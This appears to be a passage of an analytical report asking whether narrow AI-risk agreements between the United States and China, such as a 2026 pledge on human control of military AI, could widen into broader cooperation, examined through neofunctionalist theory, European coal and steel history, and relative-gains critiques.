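# Does narrow cooperation on AI risk with authoritarian states lead to wider political agreement?

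## What would count as spillover from an AI risk agreement?

In international relations, spillover is the process by which cooperation on one task creates pressure to cooperate on others, or to give shared institutions more authority. The idea goes back to David Mitrany and Ernst Haas, who argued in the mid-twentieth century that joint practical work could draw states closer. Scholars have tested it mostly on Western Europe. Governments that distrust one another now make limited agreements on AI risk, which raises the same question of whether a limited agreement between a democracy and an authoritarian state leads to broader cooperation.

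President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A new rule tightening US controls on AI chips had taken effect on the day of the summit. It requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies getting round the existing limits by renting remote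 access to chips in third countries. It credited the drafting to the National Security Council and to Bessent's department, the Treasury.

Bessent said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition". He may well be right, but if rivalry over chips cannot affect the pledge, it is not obvious that the pledge can affect anything else. There is also little to the pledge so far. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement.

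### The terms

This report calls a state authoritarian if its citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections among competing parties. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, an annual assessment of how democratic each country is, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Pew Research Center reports that 57 of the autocracies are "electoral", meaning that they hold flawed multiparty elections, and 35 are "closed". China is one of the autocracies, according to Democracy Without Borders. V-Dem still classes the United States as a democracy, but the same edition downgrades it from "liberal" to "electoral" democracy.

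A narrow technical agreement commits the parties to a single task, which officials or engineers can describe without first settling the political quarrel between them. "Technical" is meant loosely here. A shared format for reporting AI accidents is technical in the plain sense, while a promise about who decides on a military strike is narrow but concerns what states guard most closely. Börzel (2005) starts from the common view that European integration lagged seriously behind in security, even though the states involved were friendly democracies.

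Such an agreement can go three ways. It *widens* if the parties come to cooperate on more, or more deeply, than they signed up for. *Encapsulation* is the outcome in which it keeps working within its original limits and neither widens nor collapses. In *capture by rivalry*, the wider competition between the parties decides what the cooperation may cover, or whether it survives. (An agreement can also simply lapse, because the parties have finished the task or lost interest, and that is weak evidence for anything.)

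Encapsulation and capture can look alike from outside. Suppose that in 2030 the military pledge still holds and still doesn't cover chips. If both governments set that limit at the start and kept to it whether relations were good or bad, the pledge is a case of encapsulation. If joint testing of AI systems had been on the agenda and one government removed it after a quarrel over exports, the agreement is a case of capture even though it survives, because rivalry determined what it covered.

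Cooperation can also widen in a direction the democratic side did not intend. In reverse spillover, influence flows outward from the authoritarian participant, and joint bodies adopt its norms. For example, a joint committee set up to log AI accidents might eventually log political satire as an "information security incident" because the authoritarian member kept proposing it and the others wanted the accident data.

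### Three kinds of widening

People who argue about whether cooperation widens often mean different things. They may mean that the parties to an agreement start to cooperate on more subjects. They may mean that the parties give a joint body more authority, for instance by letting a commission that used to collect reports order an inspection. Or they may mean value convergence, in which the parties' political principles become more alike and stay that way.

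Scholars of European integration have long distinguished the range of issues that cooperation covers from the level of authority over them. Schmitter's *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002) treated the range of tasks and the level of authority as separate dimensions, either of which can grow. Börzel similarly distinguished the powers that states transfer to the European level from the procedures for making decisions there.

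Value convergence fits less easily into this literature. Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors shift their loyalties, expectations and activities toward a new centre. His colleague Leon Lindberg, more cautiously, referred only to expectations, as Niemann and Schmitter (2009) recount in *Neofunctionalism*. Neither definition includes one member adopting another's form of government, and there was little reason to include it, because neofunctionalists assumed that all members were already democracies. The hope that an AI agreement will make Beijing more liberal therefore goes beyond what the original theory predicted.

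One kind of spillover can happen without the others, as in this invented case. Arden is a democracy and Belmar a one-party state. They agree to warn each other when an AI system that runs a seaport fails dangerously. Ports need electricity, so after two years they add power grids, then railways, then air traffic control. They now cooperate on four subjects instead of one. Each government still issues its own warnings, and there is no joint body that could gain authority. Arden's newspapers report the failures, and a minister loses her seat over one, while Belmar classifies its failures and jails an engineer who posted about one. Neither state has moved toward the other's view of what a government owes its public. Counting agreements would show steady progress, but only in the number of subjects covered.

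Arden and Belmar have a modus vivendi, an arrangement that parties keep because it serves their present interests, not because they share principles. The Shenzhen pledge may be one too. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the same talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

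The kinds can occur separately in other ways too. Arden and Belmar could let a joint inspectorate shut down any unsafe port system, and so hand over a good deal of authority without adding a subject to their agreement. Belmar could also become a democracy through a revolution, with no agreement in place.

That last possibility makes convergence hard to measure. In 2025 the United States received a V-Dem score of 0.57, its lowest since 1965, according to Pew Research Center. If China's score did not change, the gap between the two countries narrowed that year because of American domestic politics. A researcher who took the narrower gap as a sign that contact was working would be wrong about the cause and would miss which country had moved.

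### Why spillover is hard to prove

Niemann and Schmitter point out that early writers used "spillover" to mean both further integration and the force behind it. Someone who calls a second agreement spillover because it followed a first therefore assumes a cause without arguing for it. It is safer to use "widening" for what happened and "spillover" for one possible explanation.

The main competing explanation is a general thaw in relations. Two governments that decide to get along may sign both narrow and broad agreements for that reason, without one leading to the other. The events of 2026 fit this pattern well. Trump and Xi's earlier meetings that year produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade, an extended trade truce and a promise of better communication on AI risks, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.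 Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting lists AI safety alongside narcotics, the repatriation of migrants and online fraud, and it seems unlikely that the AI talks produced the work on drugs.

George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, one of Ng's interviewees, mixed the two explanations. He thought farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chips, and suggested that the leaders might want "something relatively easy to start to show more results". He added that this could build trust. The desire for results reflects the thaw, while the trust would count as spillover only if it later made some harder agreement possible.

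A hypothetical example shows how a thaw in relations can make narrow agreements seem to lead to wider ones when they don't. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rival states, 50 of them in a thaw. Of the pairs in a thaw, 80% sign a narrow agreement and 60% later sign a wider one. Of the other pairs, 20% sign a narrow agreement and 10% later sign a wider one. Suppose also that there is no spillover, so within each group, pairs that signed a narrow agreement are exactly as likely to sign a wider one as pairs that did not. Overall, 50% of the pairs that signed a narrow agreement still go on to sign a wider one, compared with 20% of those that did not, because most of the pairs that signed were in a thaw.

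| Relations | Narrow agreement? | Pairs | Later went wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaw | Yes | 40 | 24 |
| Thaw | No | 10 | 6 |
| No thaw | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| No thaw | No | 40 | 4 |

Narrow agreements have no effect on the chance of wider ones here, even though 25 of the 50 pairs with a narrow agreement went wider (50%), compared with 10 of the 50 without (20%). Among pairs that had a thaw, 24 of the 40 with a narrow agreement and 6 of the 10 without one went wider, which is 60% in both groups. Spillover requires that pairs with a thaw and a narrow agreement be more likely to go wider than pairs with a thaw alone. To check this, a researcher needs to measure the thaw independently of the agreements, which is hard because signing agreements is much of what a thaw consists of.

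In the same table, 35 pairs reached wider agreement, and 25 of them, about 71%, had a narrow agreement first. A historian who studied only those 35 pairs would find what looks like strong evidence for starting small, because the study would leave out the 25 narrow agreements that led to no wider agreement.

Much of the writing on spillover has this slant because it grew out of one famous success. Six Western European states pooled their coal and steel industries in the early 1950s, and within a few years they set up a common market and a joint atomic energy body. They completed their customs union ahead of schedule. Niemann and Schmitter write that events seemed to support the theory until the mid-1960s, when the French president, Charles de Gaulle, brought the Community's work to a near halt. Schmitter complains that most so-called theories of regional integration are theories of European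 integration only. The Community's members were all democracies, their citizens could organise freely across borders, and another organisation handled the region's defence. None of these conditions holds between the United States and China, and a researcher who studies only cases that share them cannot find out whether they matter.

Even a fair sample would not settle the US–China case, because nobody can observe how 2027 would have gone if Trump and Xi had made no pledge about military AI. A narrow agreement could even take the place of a wider one, since leaders who can show an easy result may feel less need for a difficult one. If relations improved enough for other reasons, this harm would be hidden.

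### Telling spillover from a common cause

The best evidence of spillover is a later agreement that solves a problem the earlier one raised. Niemann and Schmitter give the classic example of a common market in coal and steel, which works badly unless its members also deal with transport, since the raw materials have to move. The Shenzhen pledge raises similar problems. According to Bessent, it covers "major" military actions, so the two militaries would eventually have to agree on what counts as major, and then on how to check on each other. A working group on those definitions would be evidence of spillover, but a cut in soybean tariffs would not, even if it came soon after the pledge.

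The order of events can also help distinguish spillover from a general thaw in relations. Spillover should reach closely related subjects first and distant ones late or never, whereas a thaw tends to bring progress on unrelated subjects together. The 2026 record is ambiguous. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and the military pledge came two months later. That sequence is consistent with spillover, but also with two summits held in a year of good relations.

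If the AI work took on new subjects or powers while relations worsened, that would be stronger evidence of spillover, because a thaw could not explain it. Survival alone would show less, because an encapsulated agreement would survive too. The trade truce that Ng describes runs only to 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the tariffs return, but the safety channel still takes up another risk, that would be better evidence of spillover than anything from the summits of 2026.

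Spillover also requires officials who ran the first agreement, learned something from it, and pressed for the second because of what they had learned. Minutes and draft texts can show this. Memoirs can too, but they may overstate the effect, since people who spent years on a diplomatic channel seldom conclude that it made no difference.

Value convergence requires stronger evidence than any of this. The state would have to change how it behaves at home, in ways the agreement does not reward, and the change would have to last after the agreement's benefits stopped. If Belmar released its engineer and began to publish its port failures, that would be early evidence of such a change. To credit the agreement, we would also want evidence that the officials who handled the warnings were among those who argued for her release.

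## Why did Mitrany and Haas expect narrow cooperation to widen?

David Mitrany published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, when many writers were planning the order that would follow the Second World War. He was an economist and public intellectual who also advised the multinational Unilever, and he thought private business already offered working examples of cooperation across borders. He hoped public bodies could do the same and so "make frontiers meaningless" (Rosenboim 2013).

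### Mitrany's argument

P. G. Bock summarised the functionalist argument in *International Integration*, an encyclopedia entry by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues. Functionalists, whose main text Mitrany wrote, believed that war was rooted in social and economic failure, so anyone who wanted peace should begin with problems like poverty and disease. Mitrany also thought that people were coming to care less about national rights and more about services. He had watched governments take on more responsibility for welfare at home, and he expected the same demand to appear internationally. He thought states were badly suited to meeting this demand because they divide the world by territory and the problems cross borders.

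Mitrany therefore proposed letting each task determine the form of its agency. A river commission needs the countries along the river, while a body for air traffic needs nearly every country and may have to act within minutes. Nobody has to decide in advance that the two will share members or powers. One of his models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public corporation that manages a river basin spanning several states. He thought nothing could be worse for such a body than a written constitution, presumably because it would fix the body's powers before anyone knew what the task required.

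All of this assumes that people can separate technical activities from political ones. Two governments that dispute a border may both want to keep cholera from crossing it, and they can work on that while the dispute continues. Mitrany planned to bypass the political question, hoping it would matter less later.

He expected it to matter less for two reasons. First, a successful agency would become a model for others, so experience gained in one field would carry over to the next. Second, citizens who relied on an international service, and experts who spent their careers providing it, would acquire loyalties that weakened the pull of nationalism. Bock adds that functionalists did not need every official to become an idealist, since an official can promote an international project for entirely national reasons.

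Mitrany promised peace but was much vaguer about political union. He predicted that agencies would first coordinate in pairs, then in groups, and then through planning bodies covering broad fields. A general political authority would eventually emerge because somebody had to coordinate the whole system. According to Bock, functionalists left that last step vague and did not think it urgent.

Mitrany's argument depended on the public, which is a problem for any agreement with an authoritarian state. Dockworkers in Belmar, the invented one-party state, may be safer because of the port warnings Belmar exchanges with Arden, but the government can keep the source of the warnings out of the newspapers. Even if the dockworkers find out and are grateful, they cannot vote for a minister who wants more cooperation with Arden.

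### What Haas changed

Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) kept Mitrany's focus on practical tasks but relied much less on goodwill. His former students and close colleagues recalled that he despised being "a mush head" more than any other intellectual failing, and that he thought idealists were the worst offenders (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, *Transformations in World Politics*, 2005).

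Haas assumed that political actors are self-interested. A steelmaker supports a common market because it wants cheaper coal or more customers, and a trade union supports it if its members stand to gain, though the two may disagree about everything else. Haas also thought that actors can learn. As Ruggie and colleagues quote him, he expected people who fail to get what they want to rethink their values, redefine their interests and try new means. He added that they choose from whatever means "the prevailing democratic order" makes available. This limit matters when one of the parties is not a democracy.

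Haas also shifted the focus from the general public to elites such as party leaders, industrialists, union officials and senior civil servants. Niemann and Schmitter explain that neofunctionalists gave public opinion little weight because they believed most Europeans would go along with integration so long as nobody asked too much of them. Haas also treated institutions as actors. While Mitrany held that the task determined the organisation, Haas thought the organisation could enlarge the task, because its employees want more powers and can persuade governments that they need to grant them.

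According to this theory, nobody has to want the final result. Politicians make one decision at a time, with poor information and a deadline, and each decision creates problems that lead to the next. Haas wrote in his article for *International Integration* that integration could proceed without deep agreement among the states, with each participant just trying to get the most out of the arrangement. This part of the theory is the most likely to appeal to someone who wants to cooperate with a rival, and critics later called it integration by stealth.

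Haas set a demanding standard for success. Loyalties and expectations must shift to a new centre whose institutions hold, or at least claim, authority over the existing states, and the process would end in a new political community. Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, points out that Haas described this community as lying on top of the old ones, not replacing them, so a French steelworker could remain French. Lindberg's 1963 definition was less demanding, since it left out loyalties and specified no end point. Under his definition, governments lose the desire and ability to run foreign and domestic policy independently. They decide jointly or hand the decision to a central body, and political actors come to expect results from this new centre.

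A researcher can test Lindberg's definition by looking at where ministers make decisions and where lobbyists go to influence them. To test Haas's, the researcher needs evidence of whether people would side with the centre or their own government if the two disagreed. By either definition, two states that only exchange warnings have not begun to integrate.

### The coal and steel treaty

Haas developed the theory from the European Coal and Steel Community, which the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed in 1950 and the planner Jean Monnet largely designed. Alter and Steinberg (2007) explain in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* that neighbouring countries feared Germany would use its dominance in coal and steel to rearm or to hold back their reconstruction. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg therefore put both industries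 under common rules.

A body called the High Authority could propose policy, fine firms, and help fund investments or forbid them. A Council of Ministers from the member governments had to approve its policy measures, a condition the Dutch had insisted on. The treaty also set up a court, an assembly of national parliamentarians, and umbrella associations for industry, employers and unions. Firms had to publish their prices, and carriers had to charge every steel firm the same transport rates whatever its nationality. The common market opened for coal, iron ore and scrap in February 1953, and for ordinary steel that May.

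Haas and Lindberg described several ways in which an arrangement like this could grow. Later scholars sorted them into functional, political and cultivated spillover.

### Functional spillover

Functional spillover occurs when officials find that they cannot finish their existing job without also working in a neighbouring sector, so governments bring that sector under common rules too. Haas called this the "expansive logic of sector integration".

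Transport was the standard example. Suppose coal costs every buyer 50 francs a tonne at the mine, but a railway charges a domestic steelmaker 10 francs a tonne to carry it and a foreign one 20 francs for the same distance. The foreign firm pays 70 francs instead of 60, about 17% more, and no rule about the price of coal can remove the difference. Once the common market has abolished tariffs, a government can still use freight rates to protect its steelmakers, so the members have to regulate freight as well or accept that the market in coal is only partly common.

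Jensen's *Neo-functionalism* gives a later example. If governments agree that workers may take jobs in any member state, nurses soon find that their qualifications are not recognized in other countries, and education policy becomes an issue for European governments to settle together.

Governments can also tolerate such a problem, and with transport they mostly did. According to Alter and Steinberg, discriminatory railway rates persisted despite the High Authority's efforts and gave local producers a hidden subsidy. Governments also rejected a proposal for a separate transport community. Transport, the textbook example of functional spillover, is therefore good evidence that the pressure existed but weaker evidence that governments gave in to it.

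### Political spillover

Political spillover needs people who want more integration and can press their governments for it. Haas paid most attention to those outside government. He wrote in *International Integration* that industrialists, dealers and unions in the coal and steel sectors began to form associations across borders while their ties to old allies at home weakened. They wanted closely related sectors under the same rules and some political control over the result. Political parties joined in for incompatible reasons. Socialists hoped the new arrangements would help expand the welfare state, while liberals hoped they would help make trade freer.

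Lindberg focused on civil servants. The later European Economic Community created so many committees and working groups that thousands of national officials met regularly. He expected them to get used to solving problems together and become less inclined to treat every meeting as a contest between national positions. Neofunctionalists later called this *engrenage*, the French word for the meshing of gears. If either process worked, governments would face demands for more integration from their own lobbies or staff, and might come to see their national interest differently.

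The record in coal and steel is mixed. French firms that used steel wanted open markets because they hoped to buy it more cheaply, so the theory was right that integration would have domestic supporters. But Alter and Steinberg report that the French government kept controlling steel prices, in breach of the treaty, and guaranteed cheap loans to the producers. West Germany helped its steelmakers with tax credits and easy loan terms. A firm that gets such help from its own government has less reason to lobby for a stronger High Authority.

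Haas also counted governments outside the group among the actors. He thought they would find themselves at a disadvantage if they stayed out, and that joining would expose them to the same pressures. He pointed to Britain, Denmark, Norway and Ireland, which tried to join the common market in the early 1960s.

### Cultivated spillover

In cultivated spillover, the staff of the common institution push for wider cooperation. They have a professional interest in a larger mandate and are well placed to get one, because they draft the proposals and mediate between the members.

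Haas argued that in ordinary diplomacy, the least willing government limits what everyone can agree to. A mediator can achieve more by persuading the parties to split the difference, and more still by combining several disputes into one deal in which each party gives up one thing and gains another. In Jensen's example, one government wants to protect farm spending and another cares about industrial policy, so they agree to support each other on both. Haas called this "upgrading the common interest" and thought it usually enlarged the institution's task, since somebody has to administer the bargain. Lindberg added that the Commission, the executive of the European Economic Community, would gradually win over national officials and interest groups by working closely with them.

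The High Authority was less successful than this suggests. In 1954 it admitted that most firms were not complying with its rules on published prices, and decided to let them depart from those prices by up to 2.5%. Haas saw the change as a sign of flexibility, but the economist William Diebold, who was studying the same institution, thought it showed that the High Authority could not enforce its own rules. French and Italian steelmakers then challenged the change in court and won. Alter and Steinberg comment that the High Authority was the only participant truly held to the rules.

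The High Authority had another opportunity in 1959, when Europe had too much coal and prices were falling. A central body should have been most useful in this kind of emergency. The treaty allowed for production quotas in a "manifest crisis", and the High Authority asked the members to declare one. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted its help, but West Germany, France and Italy refused to authorise the plan. They agreed to aid for Belgium but insisted that national governments should decide how to handle the problem.

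### From coal and steel to the common market

In 1957 the same six states signed treaties creating the European Economic Community, a general common market, and Euratom, a joint atomic energy body. Haas explained both by spillover. Businesses and unions involved in coal and steel had come to expect results that the High Authority had no power to deliver, and their demands spread to the economy as a whole. He added that Euratom arose partly because the Coal and Steel Community had been unable to resolve a major fuel crisis. This account includes all three mechanisms. Energy policy didn't work well when it covered only coal, groups with a stake in integration asked for more, and European officials encouraged them. Albert Coppé, a member of the High Authority, used similar language in *The Economic and Political Problems of Integration*, calling the Coal and Steel Community the "pilot plant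 of European unity" and discussing the defects of partial integration.

Alter and Steinberg tell the story differently. In 1954 France rejected treaties for a European defence community and a European political community. Governments then turned away from the idea of integrating one technical sector after another, and chose a broad common market with weaker enforcement. The High Authority had been able to fine firms and withhold payments, whereas the new Commission could only bring a government to court, where the judges might do no more than declare that it had broken the rules. (Alter and Steinberg also write that governments refused an atomic energy union, which is hard to square with the founding of Euratom.)

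I find neither version sufficient by itself.

Between 1952 and 1958, European cooperation expanded to more subjects, but the central body's authority over each one shrank, so "deeper integration" is only partly accurate. The cause of this expansion is also uncertain. Monnet and Schuman had wanted a wider European community from the start, and most supporters of the coal and steel plan saw it as a first step. That ambition could explain both the narrow agreement and the broad one, just as a thaw in relations could explain both kinds of agreement in the US–China case.

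Alter and Steinberg do allow for one causal link, though not one Haas expected. They argue that the High Authority's early failures reassured governments that they could integrate without ceding power to it. If so, the narrow agreement may have made the broad one easier partly because it had proved weak.

The Coal and Steel Community lasted fifty years. It represented its members when the United States complained about cheap European steel, and it helped manage a painful contraction when world demand collapsed. Alter and Steinberg find that it still produced no shift of loyalties and no spillover, and that it "performed its task and was disbanded". Considered apart from the institutions founded alongside it, the Community looks more like encapsulation than spillover.

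### How confident was Haas?

In 1958 Haas accepted the view of economists such as Pierre Uri, who worked for the Coal and Steel Community, that links between whole economies push states almost inexorably toward further integration. He therefore predicted that a European political community would emerge before the end of the transitional period in the Treaty of Rome. The treaty, which founded the European Economic Community, allowed twelve years for the transition, until the end of 1969.

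Niemann and Schmitter think that critics have overemphasised this forecast, because neofunctionalists had stopped assuming a particular end state by the early 1960s. Haas's encyclopedia article, whose references run to 1965, partly supports them. He still thought that the six members might achieve a practical union in economic and social policy by the end of the decade, but he was less sure that this would force them into a political union. He also described spillover as extremely fragile. People who discover that a decision has strengthened the centre more than they intended may like the result and ask for more, or they may decide that the decision was a mistake and pull back. Haas saw little reason to think the second response less likely. In the 1970s, after the crisis of 1965–66, he declared his own theory obsolete.

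### Which tasks and which governments

Haas expected only some agreements to spread. In *International Integration* he wrote that the ideal task is closely connected to economic welfare and has specific initial requirements, but is broad enough that nobody can complete it without new powers. Standard railway carriages and uniform road signs are specific but too trivial to change what people expect from politics. He judged defence and armaments less likely to produce spillover than common markets, and found that joint work on human rights had so far led to little integration.

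A common format for reporting AI accidents may be closer to the road signs, and a pledge about military decisions falls within defence. Mutual recognition of safety tests for medical AI, for example, would fit his description better. Companies would gain directly from selling in both markets, and the regulators would soon need to agree on who may inspect the test data.

Haas also expected cooperation to widen only between certain kinds of government. He argued that members of an open elite, recruited from much of society and not tied to a firm ideology, can work inside a joint body without feeling that they have betrayed their beliefs or their followers. He wrote that totalitarian elites do not qualify as open. A government did not have to be formally democratic, but it had to tolerate dissident groups and want to placate them. That requirement follows from political spillover, which depends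 on groups such as steelmakers and unions being able to organise, form alliances abroad and complain when their own government stands in the way.

Haas made an exception for totalitarian governments that shared a clear purpose, which he thought were as well equipped to integrate with one another as pluralist democracies. He believed communist Eastern Europe was doing so through joint economic planning. But he predicted that groups whose members had different kinds of elites and few common aims would struggle to agree on anything beyond preserving the status quo, and would stress sovereignty and non-intervention. The United States and China would form such a group, so Haas's theory gives little reason to expect an agreement between them to widen.

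He thought that only "a sudden realization of common danger" was likely to change this. The Organization of American States, with its very mixed membership, had agreed on joint action only when one of its own members posed an obvious military threat. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect on Washington and Beijing. That effect might not last, since the older scholars whose work Haas was trying to improve on had concluded that leagues and alliances tend to disappear once the danger has passed.

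## When does spillover fail, according to its critics?

In the summer of 1965 France walked out of the Community's main decision-making body, and critics of neofunctionalism had a case to argue from.

### The empty chair

The dispute began with farm subsidies. The six members of the European Economic Community had agreed to support their farmers jointly, and in 1965 needed a new way to pay for it. France, the largest farm producer, had the most to gain. That spring the Commission, led by Walter Hallstein, proposed a package in which the Community would pay for farm support out of its own income, chiefly import duties, and the European Parliament would gain more control over the budget. It was the kind of bargain Haas had admired, since France would get its farm money in exchange for giving the common institutions more power.

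President Charles de Gaulle wanted only the farm money. He also objected to the Treaty of Rome's timetable, under which the Council of Ministers would take more decisions by majority vote from January 1966. When the talks failed at the end of June, France boycotted the Council for about seven months.

The governments settled the quarrel in Luxembourg in January 1966. They kept the treaty's voting rules but agreed to look for a solution everyone could accept when a member's very important interests were at stake. France added that in such cases the talks must continue until all six agreed. The other five did not accept that reading, but for many years ministers rarely outvoted one another.

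The crisis gave the theory some support. In December 1965, while France was still boycotting the Council, it held a presidential election, and the main farmers' federation urged its members not to vote for de Gaulle. He was forced into a second round, which he won, and a few weeks later his government returned to negotiations. Haas had expected groups with a stake in integration to apply this sort of pressure. But the pressure depended on the risk that de Gaulle would lose an election, a risk Belmar's rulers do not face.

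Niemann and Schmitter add that the boycott did not stop the Community from growing in the long run. It gained its own revenue in 1970, and the Parliament gained some budgetary powers. But de Gaulle had resigned the year before, so it is hard to say how much of this came from the pressures Haas described and how much from the change of president.

### Hoffmann on welfare and security

The best-known response to the crisis was *Obstinate or Obsolete?* by the Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann (1966). He accepted that integration could work in economic matters, which he called the area of welfare. A government that loses an argument about butter can win a later one about steel, and it will accept the loss if it expects to gain overall. He thought this reasoning failed on vital issues such as defence and foreign policy. If other members can decide whether a country has nuclear weapons,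 no concession on butter makes up for losing that vote. Governments would therefore rather rely on themselves, even if this leaves them somewhat worse off, than accept a joint process whose results they cannot foresee.

Hoffmann also argued that success would make the problem worse, because it would bring members more quickly to the issues that were hardest to agree on. Jean Monnet's method relied on leaving the final goal of integration vague. Some supporters wanted Europe to become a new great power and others wanted to get away from power politics altogether, but both groups could support cutting tariffs without settling that disagreement. Agriculture already raised the question of which goal to pursue, and defence could not be discussed without answering it.

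Hoffmann was just as doubtful about integration by stealth. Its supporters hoped to consume national sovereignty "leaf by leaf like an artichoke", but governments can see this happening, and he expected them to grow more watchful as they lost more sovereignty. He thought large states would resist most because they have more to protect. Small states do relatively well out of common institutions, since most of their politics concerns welfare and they would have little weight in ordinary diplomacy. On this view, the United States and China are among the least promising pairs for spillover.

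Two parts of Hoffmann's argument have not held up. He wrote that halfway arrangements such as the Community must either "snowball or roll back", but the European Union has been more than an alliance and less than a state for decades. Integration has also come closer to the core of sovereignty than he expected. Niemann and Schmitter describe how the single market led to joint work on visas, asylum and policing. Once governments stop checking passports at their shared borders, a person admitted by one country can travel to the others, so each government depends on its neighbours' border guards. A strict asylum policy also does little if the country next door has a generous one. Economic cooperation did create pressure to cooperate on a sensitive subject in this case, but the members were allies, and they left most of their defence to NATO and national governments.

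Hoffmann's distinction is also difficult to apply to AI. Coal mining is mostly a matter of welfare, even though coal is used to make steel for tanks. An AI model that finds faults in a port's software can help either the port's engineers or an attacker, and testing that ability jointly would give each government information about the other's cyber weapons. Cooperation on AI risk may therefore begin close to the point where Hoffmann expected cooperation to stop. He also warned that disputes over security can spread back into welfare, so they may threaten even the civilian parts of an agreement.

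### Moravcsik and the importance of bargains

The American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik made the fullest case that governments drive integration in *The Choice for Europe* (1998). Domestic groups, mostly economic ones, shape what each government wants. The governments then bargain, and those that can most easily do without a deal get the best terms. Finally, they give powers to common institutions to make sure that the others keep their promises. In his account, the Commission's persuasion and the habits of its committees matter little. If Moravcsik is right, governments had reasons for both the coal and steel treaty and the common market, and the first need not have caused the second.

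Neofunctionalists reply that he overlooks what happens between negotiations. Niemann and Schmitter complain that scholars of this school study isolated events, mainly treaty negotiations, and treat each as another round of the same power game. Events in between can change what governments want in the next round. The European Court of Justice is the strongest example. In 1964 it ruled that Community law took precedence over national law, although the Treaty of Rome did not say so. Schmitter writes that the court in effect turned the treaty into a "proto-Constitution", and any later negotiation had to start from there. The example is also slightly awkward for Schmitter, who admits that neofunctionalists had paid the court little attention.

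Schmitter also suspects that the two theories are closer than Moravcsik allows. Moravcsik says that domestic interests shape what governments want. Schmitter thinks that if Moravcsik conceded that some of those interests belong to firms and associations operating across borders, his approach would be almost the same as neofunctionalism, only less specific. Moravcsik replies, with good reason, that neofunctionalists had added so many qualifications that their theory gave researchers little direction, and that it could not explain why governments facing the same pressures made different choices. Lindberg had already conceded much of the last point.

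This argument applies less to the United States and China, which have no common court to reinterpret their agreements and no commission to draft the next proposal. Their officials may learn from one another between summits, but most of what is visible fits Moravcsik's description of governments bargaining over their own interests.

### Grieco on relative gains

Hoffmann and Moravcsik both accepted that states could make many deals that leave every party better off. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states sometimes turn down such deals. He was mainly responding to scholars such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, who held that self-interested states can cooperate if institutions help to prevent cheating. Grieco thought they had overlooked that, because no higher authority protects states from one another, a government must also worry about whether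 its partner will gain more than it does and how the partner might use that advantage. Haas had written that West European governments argued less and less about how to divide benefits and more about how to increase them. On Grieco's account, states that fear each other will keep arguing about how to divide them.

Grieco expressed the idea in a formula. Let *V* be a state's own payoff, *W* its partner's payoff, and *k* the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. The value of the deal to the state is then

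*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) gives the example of a state that expects 25 units from an agreement while its partner expects 60, a gap of 35. The state values the deal at its own payoff minus *k* times the gap. If *k* is 0, it cares only about its own payoff and values the deal at 25. If *k* is 0.7, the value is 25 − 24.5, or 0.5, and the state barely accepts. If *k* is 1, the value is 25 − 35, or −10, and the state refuses, although both sides would gain. Grieco held that *k* is above zero even between allies, and it should be much higher between rivals.

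The same formula can explain why narrow agreements stay narrow. Suppose two rivals, each with a *k* of 1, consider exchanging warnings about AI accidents. The warnings are worth 3 to one and 4 to the other. The state that gains less values the deal at 3 − 1, or 2, and signs. Later they consider adding joint research on making AI systems reliable, which would raise the payoffs to 25 and 60. The same state now values the deal at 25 − 35, or −10, and refuses. Neither government has become more hostile, but the gap between the payoffs has grown by more than the smaller payoff.

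Lieshout meant his numbers as a criticism. Grieco writes as if a state will reject any deal in which its partner gains more, but under his formula a state can accept quite unequal deals if *k* is modest or the gap is small. More seriously, Grieco did not account for what happens without a deal. A government that expects to lose 40 units without an agreement should prefer an agreement it values at −10. Lieshout gives the example of a state that joins an alliance to avoid destruction by a common enemy, even though its ally gains much more. Haas made a similar exception for a sudden common danger. Whether relative gains block an AI agreement will therefore depend partly on how much each government fears having none.

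Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found another limit. Concern about relative gains can seriously impede cooperation between two states, but it matters much less when more states compete, because a state that worries about many competitors has reason to cooperate with some of them. The example shows this if we add a third rival that is outside the agreement and gains nothing. The first state still falls 35 units behind its partner, but it moves 25 ahead of the outsider. If it cares equally about both, its average loss of position is 5, and with *k* at 1 the deal is worth 20.

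Snidal's result offers little reassurance about relations between Washington and Beijing, because each treats the other as its main competitor. The Open University's *Relative gains* illustrates Grieco's point with the same pair, noting that either might give up gains in trade for fear of losing ground in security. According to Snidal, relative gains also matter less if the original situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither cheated. A warning about a dangerous fault may be such a case, if the sender gives away little and has no reason to lie.

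### What neofunctionalists changed

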